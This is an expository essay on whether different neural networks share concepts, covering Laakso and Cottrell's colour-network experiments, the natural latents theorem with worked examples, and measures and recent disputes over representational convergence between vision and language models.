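To try out the measure, Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The data came from an instrument that measures light at many wavelengths across the visible spectrum. They encoded the inputs in four ways, and thought of networks with different encodings as different "species" with different senses.

| Encoding | What the network received for each sample |
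|---|---|
| Real | Twelve light readings, each scaled to between 0 and 1 |
| Binary | The same twelve readings, each written as eight binary digits |
| Gaussian | The same twelve readings, each spread over five units that respond most strongly to different values |
| Sequential | The sample's number in the list, from 001 to 627, with one unit for each digit |

The sequential encoding contains no light readings. It works because the list was ordered by colour (115 reds, then 120 yellows, and so on), so a sample's number gives some information about its colour.

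In the first experiment, every network had three hidden units, which lie between the input and the output. Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks on each encoding, from different random starting points, and compared the distances among all 627 samples in each hidden layer. In a second experiment, they used the real encoding, now with all 61 original readings, and a variant of the sequential encoding. This time they varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task.

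| Hidden layers compared | Correlation of distances |
|---|---|
| First experiment: same encoding, different starting points | Above 0.87 |
| First experiment: real, binary and Gaussian with one another | Above 0.8 |
| First experiment: sequential with the other three | Somewhat lower |
| Second experiment: same encoding, three to ten hidden units | 0.934 on average, for both encodings |
| Second experiment: real with sequential | About 0.3 |

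The hidden layers were not copies of the inputs. In the second experiment, distances within the hidden layers correlated with distances between the inputs at an average of only 0.232 for the real encoding and 0.333 for the sequential one.

These results show that networks with different units can be compared, which some have denied. Laakso and Cottrell found that a network with three hidden units and one with ten arranged the colours in almost the same way, and they could measure this without knowing what any unit stood for.

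The evidence about different senses is weaker. Three of the four encodings rewrite the same twelve readings, and their inputs were already similar before training. Distances in the real and Gaussian inputs correlated at nearly 1, and those in the binary inputs correlated with both at about 0.6. Only the sequential encoding was almost unrelated to the rest, and it produced the lowest agreement. Laakso and Cottrell think the figure of 0.3 is most likely due to shorter training in the second experiment. They may be right, but the networks' internal arrangements still differed considerably even though they had learned to sort the same samples under the same five labels.

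The labels probably account for some of the high correlations. A network trained to give all reds the same answer tends to place them close together and away from the blues. Two such networks will have the same pairs close together and the same pairs far apart, even if they arrange the shades of red quite differently. That difference would barely affect the correlation over all pairs.

### Similar structure and different content

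Churchland welcomed Laakso and Cottrell's experiment as a decisive answer to his critics. Fodor and Lepore replied that it addressed a different question. Their objection concerned dimensions that are properties, such as hardness or nose width, but the dimensions of a hidden layer are the activity levels of its units. Two networks may arrange their internal states alike without this showing that the states mean the same. To connect arrangement to meaning, Laakso and Cottrell rely on Churchland's own theory, in which distances capture meaning. Anyone who accepts the theory can therefore use their measure to compare meanings, but the measure gives Fodor and Lepore no independent reason to accept the theory.

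Fodor and Lepore also describe two people who both think of rocks in terms of hardness, colour and weight. One of them has a further dimension, animacy, and considers rocks much more animate than turtles. The two agree on every dimension they share, but it would be odd to say that they have the same concept of a rock. Fodor and Lepore use this example against Churchland's suggestion that a smaller space can be found inside a larger one. It is a weaker objection to the distance measure, which uses all the dimensions of each network and would normally detect an extra one.

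Whether the extra dimension lowers the correlation depends on the items in the test. If someone tested the two people only on rocks, and one of them considered all rocks equally animate, the extra dimension would add nothing to any distance and the correlation could be perfect. Adding a turtle to the test would reveal the difference.

Fodor and Lepore objected more generally to replacing sameness of meaning with similarity. Things are always similar in some respect, and the respect in which they differ may be the important one. A landscape with a tiger in it is very similar to the same landscape without the tiger. Likewise, two networks could have a high overall correlation and still differ on the one distinction a user cares about.

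Later critics found other gaps. *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* argues that the colour experiments cannot help Churchland with people whose different histories have given them different background beliefs. The networks had no such differences, since they all learned from the same samples with the same labels. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that representational similarity analysis, a widely used method that also compares relations between items, can mislead researchers about the mechanisms inside complex systems.

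In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) make a similar argument against recent claims that large models converge on one representation of reality as they grow. They begin with what Fodor called the disjunction problem. Suppose a certain brain state occurs whenever a person sees a dog, and therefore means "dog". In poor light, a horse sometimes causes the same state. If the state means whatever causes it, it means "dog, or horse in poor light", and the person who took the horse for a dog made no mistake. An account of meaning has to explain why this was a mistake, and why the state is about the dog rather than the pattern of light that reached the eye, which was equally part of the cause.

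Measures of structure do not help determine what a model's states are about. Landau and Keren accept that such measures can show that two models organise their inputs in similar ways. But if a state in one model could be about dogs alone, or about dogs and badly lit horses, finding the same arrangement in another model leaves both possibilities open for both models.

Suppose one colour network is trained on light readings and another on serial numbers, and they arrange all 627 samples identically. The state that red samples produce corresponds to a certain kind of light in the first network and to a place among the first 115 entries of the list in the second. If someone then adds a red sample as number 628, the first network should classify it as red. The second receives only the number, so it will probably give the sample the colour of those just before it, which are not red. The two categories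 matched on every observed sample, so even a perfect correlation would not have revealed the difference.

Comparing more cases helps when the agents have seen different things. Adrian and Plaza, in *An Approach to Interaction-Based Concept Convergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that two agents may have a disagreement that neither can detect from its own examples. Suppose the shop has seen rhubarb but no tomatoes, cucumbers or pumpkins, and the garden has seen those three but no rhubarb. Judging by its own produce, each would conclude that its own "Fruit" is the wider category. They need the combined cases to see that each category includes something the other leaves out. In Adrian and Plaza's method, the agents exchange the rules that define their concepts, apply each other's rules to their own examples and report the results, so they need not send every example. This method would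 not have revealed the difference between the two colour networks before sample 628 existed, because their categories agreed on every earlier sample.

Landau and Keren think a better account of content would look at what a representation is for. Philosophers who take this approach say that a state represents whatever it has the function of tracking. Older versions derive that function from evolution, which AI models have not undergone. Landau and Keren favour the philosopher Nicholas Shea's version, in which learning and design can also give a state its function. They recommend studying how later parts of a model use a state and how that use contributes to success or failure at a task.

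This approach might well show that both colour networks have a state for red, because Laakso and Cottrell trained both to label red samples correctly. The network with the serial numbers would then share the concept and be wrong about sample 628. But if a concept is the category that a system actually uses to sort cases, the two networks have different concepts, and the network with the serial numbers applies its own correctly. Davidson described this choice between a difference of belief and a difference of concept. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour from each network, including its answer for sample 628.

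A receiver that learned "red" from the second network would inherit that network's dependence on the list under either description. To detect this dependence beforehand, an engineer would have to test samples whose colour and position disagree, or trace which inputs the network relies on. Even more usefully, the natural latent theorem gives conditions under which two systems that predict the same world must arrive at categories that translate into each other.

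## When one agent's concepts can be expressed in another's

Two models can predict every observation equally well and still explain the observations with different internal variables, much as Quine's rival translations fit everything a speaker would say. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about which of one model's variables can still be expressed in terms of the other's. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of the same two observables, X₁ and X₂. Each model also contains a latent, a variable that the agent infers rather than observes. Alice does not know which latent Bob uses, but she wants to be sure that hers is a function of his, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers.

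The theorem uses two conditions. A latent Λ mediates between the observables if they are independent of each other given its value:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

A latent is redundant if either observable alone is enough to recover it, which means that there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A natural latent meets both conditions.

Suppose a depot receives crates, each holding only plums or only cherries. One camera photographs a fruit at the top of the crate, and another photographs a fruit at the bottom. Each photograph shows the kind of fruit and whether it is bruised. One fruit in ten is bruised, whatever its kind. If Alice's latent is the kind of fruit in the crate, it is natural, because either photograph reveals the kind, and once Alice knows it, a bruise in one photograph gives her no information about the other photograph.

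Bob might organise his model quite differently.

| Bob's latent | Does it mediate? | Does it determine the kind of fruit? |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier, where two suppliers send only plums and two send only cherries | Yes | Yes |
| Everything in the top photograph | Yes | Yes |
| The season, where most summer crates hold cherries | No, because a cherry in one photograph still makes a cherry in the other certain | No |

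Suppose Alice sorts fruit by kind and Bob sorts it by supplier. If all the plums come from two suppliers who send nothing else, Bob can express Alice's category "plum" as "from one of these two suppliers", though he may have no category for plums himself. Alice can't express Bob's category for either supplier, because knowing that a fruit is a plum doesn't tell her which of the two sent it.

### The proof in both directions

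The theorem assumes that the two models give the same probabilities for X₁ and X₂ and that both latents mediate. Under these assumptions, Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

A natural latent is enough because Bob's latent must then determine Alice's. Suppose some value of Bob's latent left the kind of fruit open, say with even odds of plum or cherry. Because his latent mediates, his model treats the photographs as independent once that value is fixed, so half the time it would predict a plum in one and a cherry in the other. Alice's model never predicts such a pair, and the two models agree, so this is impossible. In general, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent given Bob's latent, yet they are always equal. A quantity that is independent of itself cannot vary, so each value of Bob's latent allows only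 one value of Alice's.

The other direction follows from Bob's freedom to choose any mediator as his latent. He may choose X₁ itself, which is a valid mediator because, once the whole top photograph is known, nothing more can be learned from it about the bottom one. If Alice's guarantee covers every mediator, her latent must therefore be a function of X₁. Bob could also have chosen X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ as well. Her latent is then redundant, meaning that either photograph alone determines it. If her latent were the supplier, she would have no guarantee, because a photograph of a plum does not reveal which of the two plum suppliers sent it.

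A commenter in the online discussion of *Natural Latents* points out that this step needs the guarantee to hold for all possible Bobs, since only then can X₁ and X₂ be substituted for his latent. But a particular Bob may well track suppliers too, in which case Alice's latent translates perfectly even though it is not natural. Alice needs naturalness when she knows nothing about Bob's latent except that it mediates.

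It also follows that a natural latent is the largest redundant variable and the smallest mediator, meaning that every other mediator contains all of its information. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents over the same observables, each latent is a function of the other, so the two can differ only in the labels of their values.

### Coins and gases

Few real variables meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version that allows for errors. They measure these errors in bits of entropy, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. For two observables, if mediation fails by at most ε₁ bits and redundancy by at most ε₂, the mediator determines the redundant variable to within ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits.

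In their worked example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and computes the median, which here indicates whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are the observables. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates between the batches exactly and ε₁ is zero.

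The redundant variable is the median of the first batch. The first batch gives it exactly, and the second batch usually gives it too. Summing over all 1,001² possible pairs of head counts, Wentworth and Lorell find that the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the median. A rough check gives about 0.06 bits. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03, so the second batch leaves real doubt only when the bias is within 0.03 of a half. This happens about 6% of the time, and the doubt is then roughly one bit.

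The theorem now implies that someone who knows the bias can have at most 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the median. With a bias of 0.7 there is practically no uncertainty, but with a bias of 0.51 about a quarter of all batches would still have more tails than heads. Keeping the two redundancy errors separate lowers the limit to 0.058 bits, because the first batch determines its own median perfectly and so one of the errors is zero.

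The median is redundant but does not mediate, so it is not a natural latent. If Carol knows only that heads came up more often in both batches, learning that the first contained 900 heads would still lead her to expect about 900 in the second. Wentworth and Lorell expect the bias to be approximately natural in examples of this kind, but Carol cannot recover the exact bias from either batch, so she has to round it. If she rounds to the nearest tenth, she can usually recover the value, but the batches remain dependent. Given a rounded bias of 0.7, for example, seeing 740 heads in one batch would still lead her to expect more than 700 in the next. If she rounds to the nearest hundredth, the dependence nearly disappears, but 1,000 flips are too few to settle which hundredth is right.

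Wentworth and Lorell use temperature to build intuition. Take a gas at equilibrium in a closed container and divide it into chunks that each hold a great many molecules. Every chunk gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, so temperature is redundant. Chunks that are not too close together are also approximately independent given the temperature. *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth's yearly account of his research, explains why. Each collision multiplies any uncertainty about the molecules' velocities, so after a short time an observer can predict the gas only from quantities that collisions don't change, which are its total energy, the number of molecules and the volume.

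Bob might track the position and velocity of every molecule in one chunk without having a concept of temperature. He could still compute the temperature from the molecules' average kinetic energy. Alice's concept is therefore a function of his variables, though his model may not single it out.

### What has to hold for the guarantee to apply

The agents can disagree about the rest of the world as long as they give the same probabilities for the two observables. Two trained networks rarely agree exactly even on those probabilities. If Bob believed that one crate in a hundred held a mixture, his latent could have a value "mixed" that left the kind of fruit open. This would leave only about 0.01 bits of uncertainty on average, but the theorem's error terms cover only failures of mediation and redundancy, not disagreement about predictions. The theorem also does not apply to the colour networks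 where one side received light readings and the other received serial numbers, because those networks had no observables in common.

The agents must divide the data into the same parts, as well as agree on the data itself. Suppose the depot's photographs were filed differently, with the kind of fruit in one record and both bruises in another. The two records are independent, since bruises do not depend on kind. Bob could then predict them perfectly with a latent that never varied, and Alice would lose her guarantee even though nothing about the fruit had changed. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the parts as separate in space or time, a division that most agents with bodies or cameras could plausibly share. It is less obvious what the parts should be for two systems that trade in contracts or software.

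*Condensation*, a review of Sam Eisenstat's theory of that name, describes the theory's goals and methods as similar to those of natural latents. The theory deals with a whole collection of latents and records which of them bear on which observables, like a library catalogue that lists the books to fetch for a given question. *Condensation and Relevance* notes that the theory also assumes the agents already agree on a few given variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments, and derives their agreement on more abstract concepts from there.

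To mediate, Bob's latent has to explain everything that connects the two parts. If Bob is a neural network that predicts the bottom photograph from the top one, everything he uses has to pass through each layer in turn. The activations of any one layer therefore mediate between the photographs in his model, provided that no connection bypasses the layer. If his predictions are right, those activations determine the kind of fruit. This guarantee applies only to the layer as a whole. In an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice models a series of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob models them with a large neural network. Her "bias" might depend on thousands of his activations, with no single feature that corresponds to it.

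The remaining premise is that a natural latent exists, and often none does. An exact one exists only if the two observables always satisfy some equation f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) and are independent given that shared value. Suppose two rain gauges each report "wet" half the time and agree nine times in ten. Every combination of reports sometimes occurs, so the equation can always hold only if f₁ and f₂ are constant. The reports are still correlated given a constant, so no exact natural latent exists.

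Allowing approximations does not help in this case. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), by Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen, describes two simple candidates available for any pair of observables. The results below compare these candidates with actual rain for the two gauges, assuming each gauge errs independently about 5% of the time.

| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy error |
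|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0.53 bits | None |
| A copy of one gauge's report | None | 0.47 bits, from the other gauge |
| Whether it rained | None | 0.30 bits, from either gauge |

If Alice's latent is whether it rained, the theorem allows up to 0.60 of its one bit of uncertainty to remain once Bob's latent is known. So even an ordinary, useful concept can have only a weak guarantee, because neither part of the evidence is enough on its own to determine whether the concept applies.

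Rain becomes very nearly a natural latent between the two sites if each gauge is replaced with a station of eleven gauges that err independently, because a majority vote at either station will be wrong fewer than once in 100,000 times. Wentworth and Lorell make the same point with 1,000 rolls of a die, where treating the rolls as two batches of 500 should give much better limits than treating them as 1,000 separate observables. This suggests that concepts are easiest to translate when large, separate portions of the world each contain plenty of evidence for them.

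### Latents that the evidence never settles

In a draft from March 2025, Wentworth and Lorell used a weaker form of redundancy, requiring only that leaving out any one observable lose no information about the latent. With two observables, this means that each gives as much information about the latent as both together, even if neither determines its value. A reader of one of their posts illustrated this with a bathroom mirror that fogs up and skin that gets goose pimples, both depending on the temperature. Someone who has seen the mirror may learn nothing more about the temperature from looking at the skin, and still not know what the temperature is.

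Under the weaker condition, Bob's latent would determine only the probabilities of Alice's, and only if the observables were also assumed to be the sole link between the two latents. In the post that introduced the September version, *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell describe the earlier paper as mediocre, mainly because of this. The September version applies to fewer latents but gives a cleaner result. In the mirror example, a latent that meets the stricter condition might be whether the temperature is above a certain point, as long as the mirror and the skin change at about the same temperature.

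In August 2025 they had announced, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a proof that the stricter kind always exists when the weaker kind does, with errors of comparable size. Harwood and Gillen found a step in the proof that fails. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* still gives numerical evidence for the claim. In small cases, the best latent of the stricter kind had at most about 1.82 times the total error of the best latent of the weaker kind. A new, computer-checked proof followed in August 2026, although the upper bound it guarantees on this ratio is far larger than 1.82. The theorem about Alice and Bob does not depend on this result, but the result makes the theorem more widely applicable, because an agent that finds a latent of the weaker kind now knows that one with the full guarantee exists nearby, if the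 errors are small enough.

### Whether different systems will use natural latents

The theorem describes only what follows if Alice's latent is natural. The natural abstraction hypothesis is the much broader claim that the physical world allows compact summaries, that very different minds will come to use the same ones, and that many human concepts are among them.

Wentworth and Lorell offer two reasons to expect this. First, a system with limited capacity to store or pass on information does best to keep only what it needs to predict one part of the world from another, and a natural latent is the smallest variable that holds this information. Second, a system that must cope with faulty or missing inputs does best to rely on information that several inputs confirm, and a natural latent is the largest variable made up of such information. They also cite evidence that concepts converge. Babies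 learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must already have narrowed down what it could mean, and separately trained networks often have similar representations.

Critics reply that shared training data could explain the similarity between networks. Cameras record the light that human eyes see, and people photograph and write about what interests them. A vision model and a language model may both have a concept of a car because people photograph and describe cars in consistent ways. A network that learned only from simulations of folding proteins might represent the world using quite different variables. The critics add that physicists use different concepts at different scales, and that even describing a gas by its temperature depends on choosing a level of detail.

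This objection leaves the theorem intact, since it concerns how often the premises hold. It seems right about the evidence, because studying networks that all learned from human records cannot show what would happen without those records. The dispute matters less for two systems that both learned from such records, since either explanation gives some reason to expect common concepts. The explanations lead to different expectations when one system learns mainly from sources the other has never encountered, such as a new kind of instrument. The two systems may then lack common observables, in which case the theorem would not apply. The critics and Wentworth disagree less about the gas than they seem to, because his argument holds only after some time has passed, and a natural latent is always relative to a choice of parts.

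A reader of *The Plan* raised a different doubt, that concepts such as love and humour depend on the architecture of the mind that has them. An AI could presumably learn to predict what makes people laugh, and some summary might be natural over people's reactions. But people apply the concept of humour to new cases partly by finding things funny, and a system that doesn't find anything funny might apply the same summary differently.

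### When nobody knows the translation

Even when all the premises hold, Alice knows only that some function turns Bob's latent into hers. In the depot they could find it quickly, since one labelled crate from each of the four suppliers would be enough. If Bob's latent is the state of every molecule in a chunk of gas, no list of examples could cover the possibilities, and someone has to discover that the average energy is what matters. *The Plan* lists related gaps in the theory. The theory covers what information agents need to pass around, but includes little about how to represent it or about the laws that connect one latent with another. Wentworth and Lorell write that agents that want to communicate must still do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which latents.

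AI safety researchers have described a case in which examples may even point to the wrong translation. One system models the world as objects such as cats, while another models it as a mass of small moving parts, with no variable for cats. Both can predict what a camera in a room will record. The desired translation turns each state of the second model into a state of the first by grouping the parts into objects, which loses some detail. For example, if the second system tracks bacteria and the first has no such concept, the first will represent a patient's illness as chance.

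A rival translation uses the second model to generate the video that the camera would record, then works out what the first system would conclude from watching it, without ever matching parts to objects.

| Situation | Translation from parts to objects | Translation by way of the video |
|---|---|---|
| A cat is in the room and the camera works | Cat | Cat |
| The room is empty and someone has altered the camera to show a cat | No cat, altered camera | Cat |

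The two translations give the same answers as long as the camera works, so no example from those situations can distinguish them. If the people who label the examples also rely on the video, they will write "cat" in the second situation too, and their labels will favour the wrong translation. The wrong translation may also be easier for a system to learn, because it needs only the two models, while the one we want also needs a correspondence between them, which may be complicated.

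The theorem does not help here, because a natural latent is always recoverable from the observables. A real cat and a perfect fake produce the same video, so no natural latent over parts of that video can distinguish them. Adding observables, such as a pressure sensor under the cat's cushion, would help unless someone tampered with the sensor too.

Another idea is to check how a translation behaves under small changes, such as turning the camera slightly to the left. We could make the change in the model of parts and then translate, or translate first and then make the change in the model of objects. A good translation should give the same result either way. The rival translation ought to fail some of these tests, because it reports a cat when a fake is perfect and an altered camera when the fake has a visible flaw, although the two situations are almost the same. But to run the test, we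 have to know which change in the moving parts counts as turning the camera, and that is already part of the translation we were looking for.

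## Measuring the overlap between two models' representations

Finding a translation between two systems can be hard, so researchers who can inspect both often start with the easier task of measuring how closely their representations correspond. Laakso and Cottrell's correlation of distances was an early way to do this, and many others have followed.

### Four measures on one example

Suppose model A and model B each place six items on a line.

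| | Plum | Cherry | Carrot | Parsnip | Spinach | Lettuce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Position in B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 |

Both models group the items into fruits, roots and leaves, but the middle group is the roots in A and the leaves in B.

Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the overall layout. Write X for the table of A's activations, with one row per item and one column per unit, and Y for B's. After subtracting each column's mean,

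CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F · ‖YᵀY‖_F),

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. It measures whether pairs of items that lie in the same direction from the centre in one model also do so in the other.

When each model has a single unit, CKA is the squared correlation between the two lists of positions. The mean position is 10.5 in both models. The squared deviations sum to 401.5 in each, and the products of A's deviations with B's sum to 201.5. CKA is therefore (201.5 / 401.5)², or about 0.25. Large distances count most, so the swap of roots and leaves outweighs the agreement within each group. Shifting, rotating, mirroring or uniformly enlarging either arrangement would not change the score, but stretching it in one direction generally would.

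Procrustes distance rotates or mirrors one arrangement until it lies as close as possible to the other. If both tables are centred and scaled so that their squared entries add up to 1, then

d(X, Y)² = min ‖X − YQ‖²_F = 2 − 2‖XᵀY‖_*,

where Q ranges over all rotations and reflections, and ‖·‖_* adds up a table's singular values, which here give the strength of agreement along each direction. The squared distance is 0 for identical shapes and at most 2. In the example, Q can only keep B's line as it is or flip it, and the best result is about 1.0. Procrustes distance ignores the same changes as CKA. It gives weaker directions of agreement more weight, because CKA uses the squares of the singular values.

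The mutual nearest-neighbour score asks only which items are close to which. For each item i, list its k nearest neighbours in each model, N_A(i) and N_B(i), and take the average share that the two lists have in common:

(1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

With k = 1 the score is 1, because every item has the same nearest neighbour in both models (plum's is cherry, carrot's is parsnip). With k = 2 it drops to 0.5, because every item has a different second neighbour in the two models. The measure ignores how far away the neighbours are and any neighbours beyond the first k.

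Stitching tests whether one model can use the other's activations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual form, in which an input passes through the first layers of one network, a newly trained affine layer, and the remaining layers of the other network. The affine layer translates the first network's activations for the second in a simple way, multiplying them by a matrix and adding a constant. The score is how well the combined network does its task.

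If B's later layers recognise fruits by checking whether the position is below 5, A's positions would work unchanged. But if they recognise roots by checking whether the position is above 15, no affine layer can make A's positions work, because it can shift, stretch or flip A's line but the roots stay in the middle. A small neural network in place of the affine layer could rearrange the groups, but success would then reveal less about A and B, because the network would have done part of the sorting.

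| Measure | What it ignores | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Shifts, rotations, reflections and overall size | 0.25 |
| Procrustes distance | The same | Squared distance of 1.0, on a scale from 0 to 2 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | All distances, and everything beyond the first k neighbours | 1 for k = 1, and 0.5 for k = 2 |
| Stitching | Differences that the added layer can undo or that the later layers do not use | Works for fruits, fails for roots |

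### The claim that models converge

Huh and colleagues claim that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They named this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of real things. On this view, photographs and captions are partial records of the same world, and models that learn enough from either will represent that world. If that is right, explaining concepts between capable models should become easier as the models improve.

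"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" argues that models' representations converge as the models grow larger and are trained for more tasks. According to the paper, fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so a model trained for more tasks has fewer options, and a larger model is more likely to be able to reach the best of them. The paper accepts that this convergence is limited when models have different senses, since touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

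"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, training data and objective. Models that could solve more of a standard set of visual tasks agreed more with each other about which photographs of places were nearest neighbours. The paper also compared vision models with language models, giving the vision models images from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its nearest neighbours among the captions matched the vision model's nearest neighbours among the images.

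*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but disputes that they converge to an endpoint. It argues that the endpoint Huh and colleagues describe, a "statistical model of reality", is not itself a representation, so representations cannot converge to it. This objection does not affect the measurements of alignment. Two models could still grow more similar to each other without approaching a common endpoint, and that similarity would be enough for knowledge transfer between a sender and a receiver.

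### Comparing scores with a shuffled baseline

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the size of a model can inflate such scores. Suppose two models give 1,000 items random activations in 8,000 dimensions. With so many dimensions, any two items lie almost at right angles, so in both models each item resembles only itself. The two layouts therefore look alike, and linear CKA is about 0.89, although the models have nothing in common. With 100 dimensions it would be about 0.09. Gröger and colleagues repeated comparisons of vision and language models in which the number of dimensions ranged from 0.19 to 8 times the number of items.

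The number of layers also matters, because researchers usually report the best score over all pairs of layers. Comparing a 24-layer model with a 32-layer model gives 768 pairs, and the highest of 768 chance scores will be well above their average.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the items of one model so that images no longer belong to their captions, and compute the score again. They repeat this many times and find the threshold τ that shuffled data exceed at most 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

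s_cal = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ)),

where s is the original score. When s is the best score over all pairs of layers, they also take the best score after each shuffle, so that τ allows for the search.

In the six-item example, CKA averages 0.2 after a random shuffle, so the score of 0.25 is barely above chance. The nearest-neighbour score also averages 0.2 after shuffling, far below the observed 1. But one shuffle in 15 keeps all three groups together, so even a perfect score on six items would not be statistically significant at the 5% level.

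Gröger and colleagues applied the method to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for nearest neighbours it stayed near 0.85. The distances to those neighbours, however, did not match between models. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are near each other but not on the overall geometry, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

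Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) point out in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that Huh and colleagues had already seen only a very weak trend with CKA. They offer a reason why two networks might give an item the same neighbours but different distances to them. In their model, each item has a few attributes, and a network represents the item by adding up one direction per attribute. Two networks may both represent plums and cherries as sweet and as having a stone, but weight these attributes differently. Items that share many attributes will then be close together in both networks, while the exact distances depend on each network's weights. They prove that this holds when noise and interference between attributes are small.

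### Structure, layers and captions

Later in 2026, three replies questioned different parts of this picture. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that CKA and the neighbour score differ in two ways. CKA covers all items and compares numerical values, while the neighbour score covers only nearby items and ignores the values. To separate the two differences, the paper uses a measure that covers the whole arrangement but ignores distances. It builds a minimum spanning tree for each model, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the items, and counts the links that appear in both trees.

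On the same 204 pairs of models, this overlap also grew with model size after calibration, and it closely tracked the neighbour score (rank correlation 0.968). You et al. then gave each shared link or neighbour a lower weight if the two models disagreed about its length. The τ in this table is their own setting and is unrelated to the threshold above. Smaller values penalise disagreement more.

| Setting | Weight of a link whose lengths differ by 10% | Neighbour score kept | Tree score kept |
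|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| τ = 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| τ = 0.01 | Below 0.001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter penalty always lowers the scores, so the drop alone is weak evidence. The scores for both neighbours and trees also rose less steeply with model size as the penalty became stricter, which is stronger evidence. You et al. conclude that structure converges at both scales and that distances converge much less.

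It is unclear how much the tree measure captures beyond nearest neighbours. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, note that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the six-item example, the trees for A and B share the three links within the groups but differ in the two longer links that connect the groups. Across 136 pairs of vision and language models, Shi and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the shared links. The remaining links matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs, but whether they match more in larger models is unsettled.

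Shi and colleagues also think the calibration itself may have removed the trend in CKA. A layer's chance score depends on how many dimensions its activations effectively use. When researchers calibrate the best score over all layers, the threshold follows the layer with the highest chance score, which may not be the layer where the two models really agree. For example, if a small model scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.20, and a larger one scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.45, their calibrated scores are about 0.38 and 0.27, so the larger model looks less similar after calibration.

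The test covered four families of language models, each compared with 17 vision models. The figures are average rank correlations between CKA and language model size.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues calibrated CKA at a fixed layer (the middle or the last), the trend kept its direction in all four families. They therefore consider global convergence an open question.

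LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA contributed only three sizes each, so the evidence from them is thin. Preparing the data differently could also reverse the result. Huh and colleagues clip extreme activations before scaling each item to the same length. When Shi and colleagues left out the clipping, the trends for BLOOMZ at the middle layer went from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for nearest neighbours. The neighbour trend therefore also depends on how the data is prepared, even though calibration barely changes it.

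The score also depends on the number of items. An earlier critique by Koepke and colleagues found that neighbour agreement between vision and language models drops sharply on larger collections. When Shi and colleagues went from 256 images to 16,384 with k fixed at 10, the typical score also fell, from 0.091 to 0.0085. The ten nearest neighbours are much closer to the item in a larger collection, so agreement depends on finer distinctions. But chance agreement fell even faster, so the score rose from about 2 to about 14 times the chance level. When k grew in proportion to the collection, the score stayed roughly stable.

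Koepke and colleagues also reported that the link with capability disappears in newer language models. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) suspected that the captions were the cause. They compared 21 language models, including recent ones, with the vision model DINOv3, and correlated the neighbour score with accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

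| Images and captions | Correlation with MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| CC3M, short machine-written captions | 0.26 |
| WIT, short and noisy Wikipedia captions | 0.46 |
| DOCCI, long and detailed human captions | 0.66 |
| DOCCI, captions cut to about a tenth of their length | 0.59 |

Calibration left the figure of 0.66 unchanged. The results with shortened captions suggest that caption quality matters more than length. With only 21 models, chance could explain much of the difference between 0.46 and 0.66, so the case for clean captions is plausible but uncertain.

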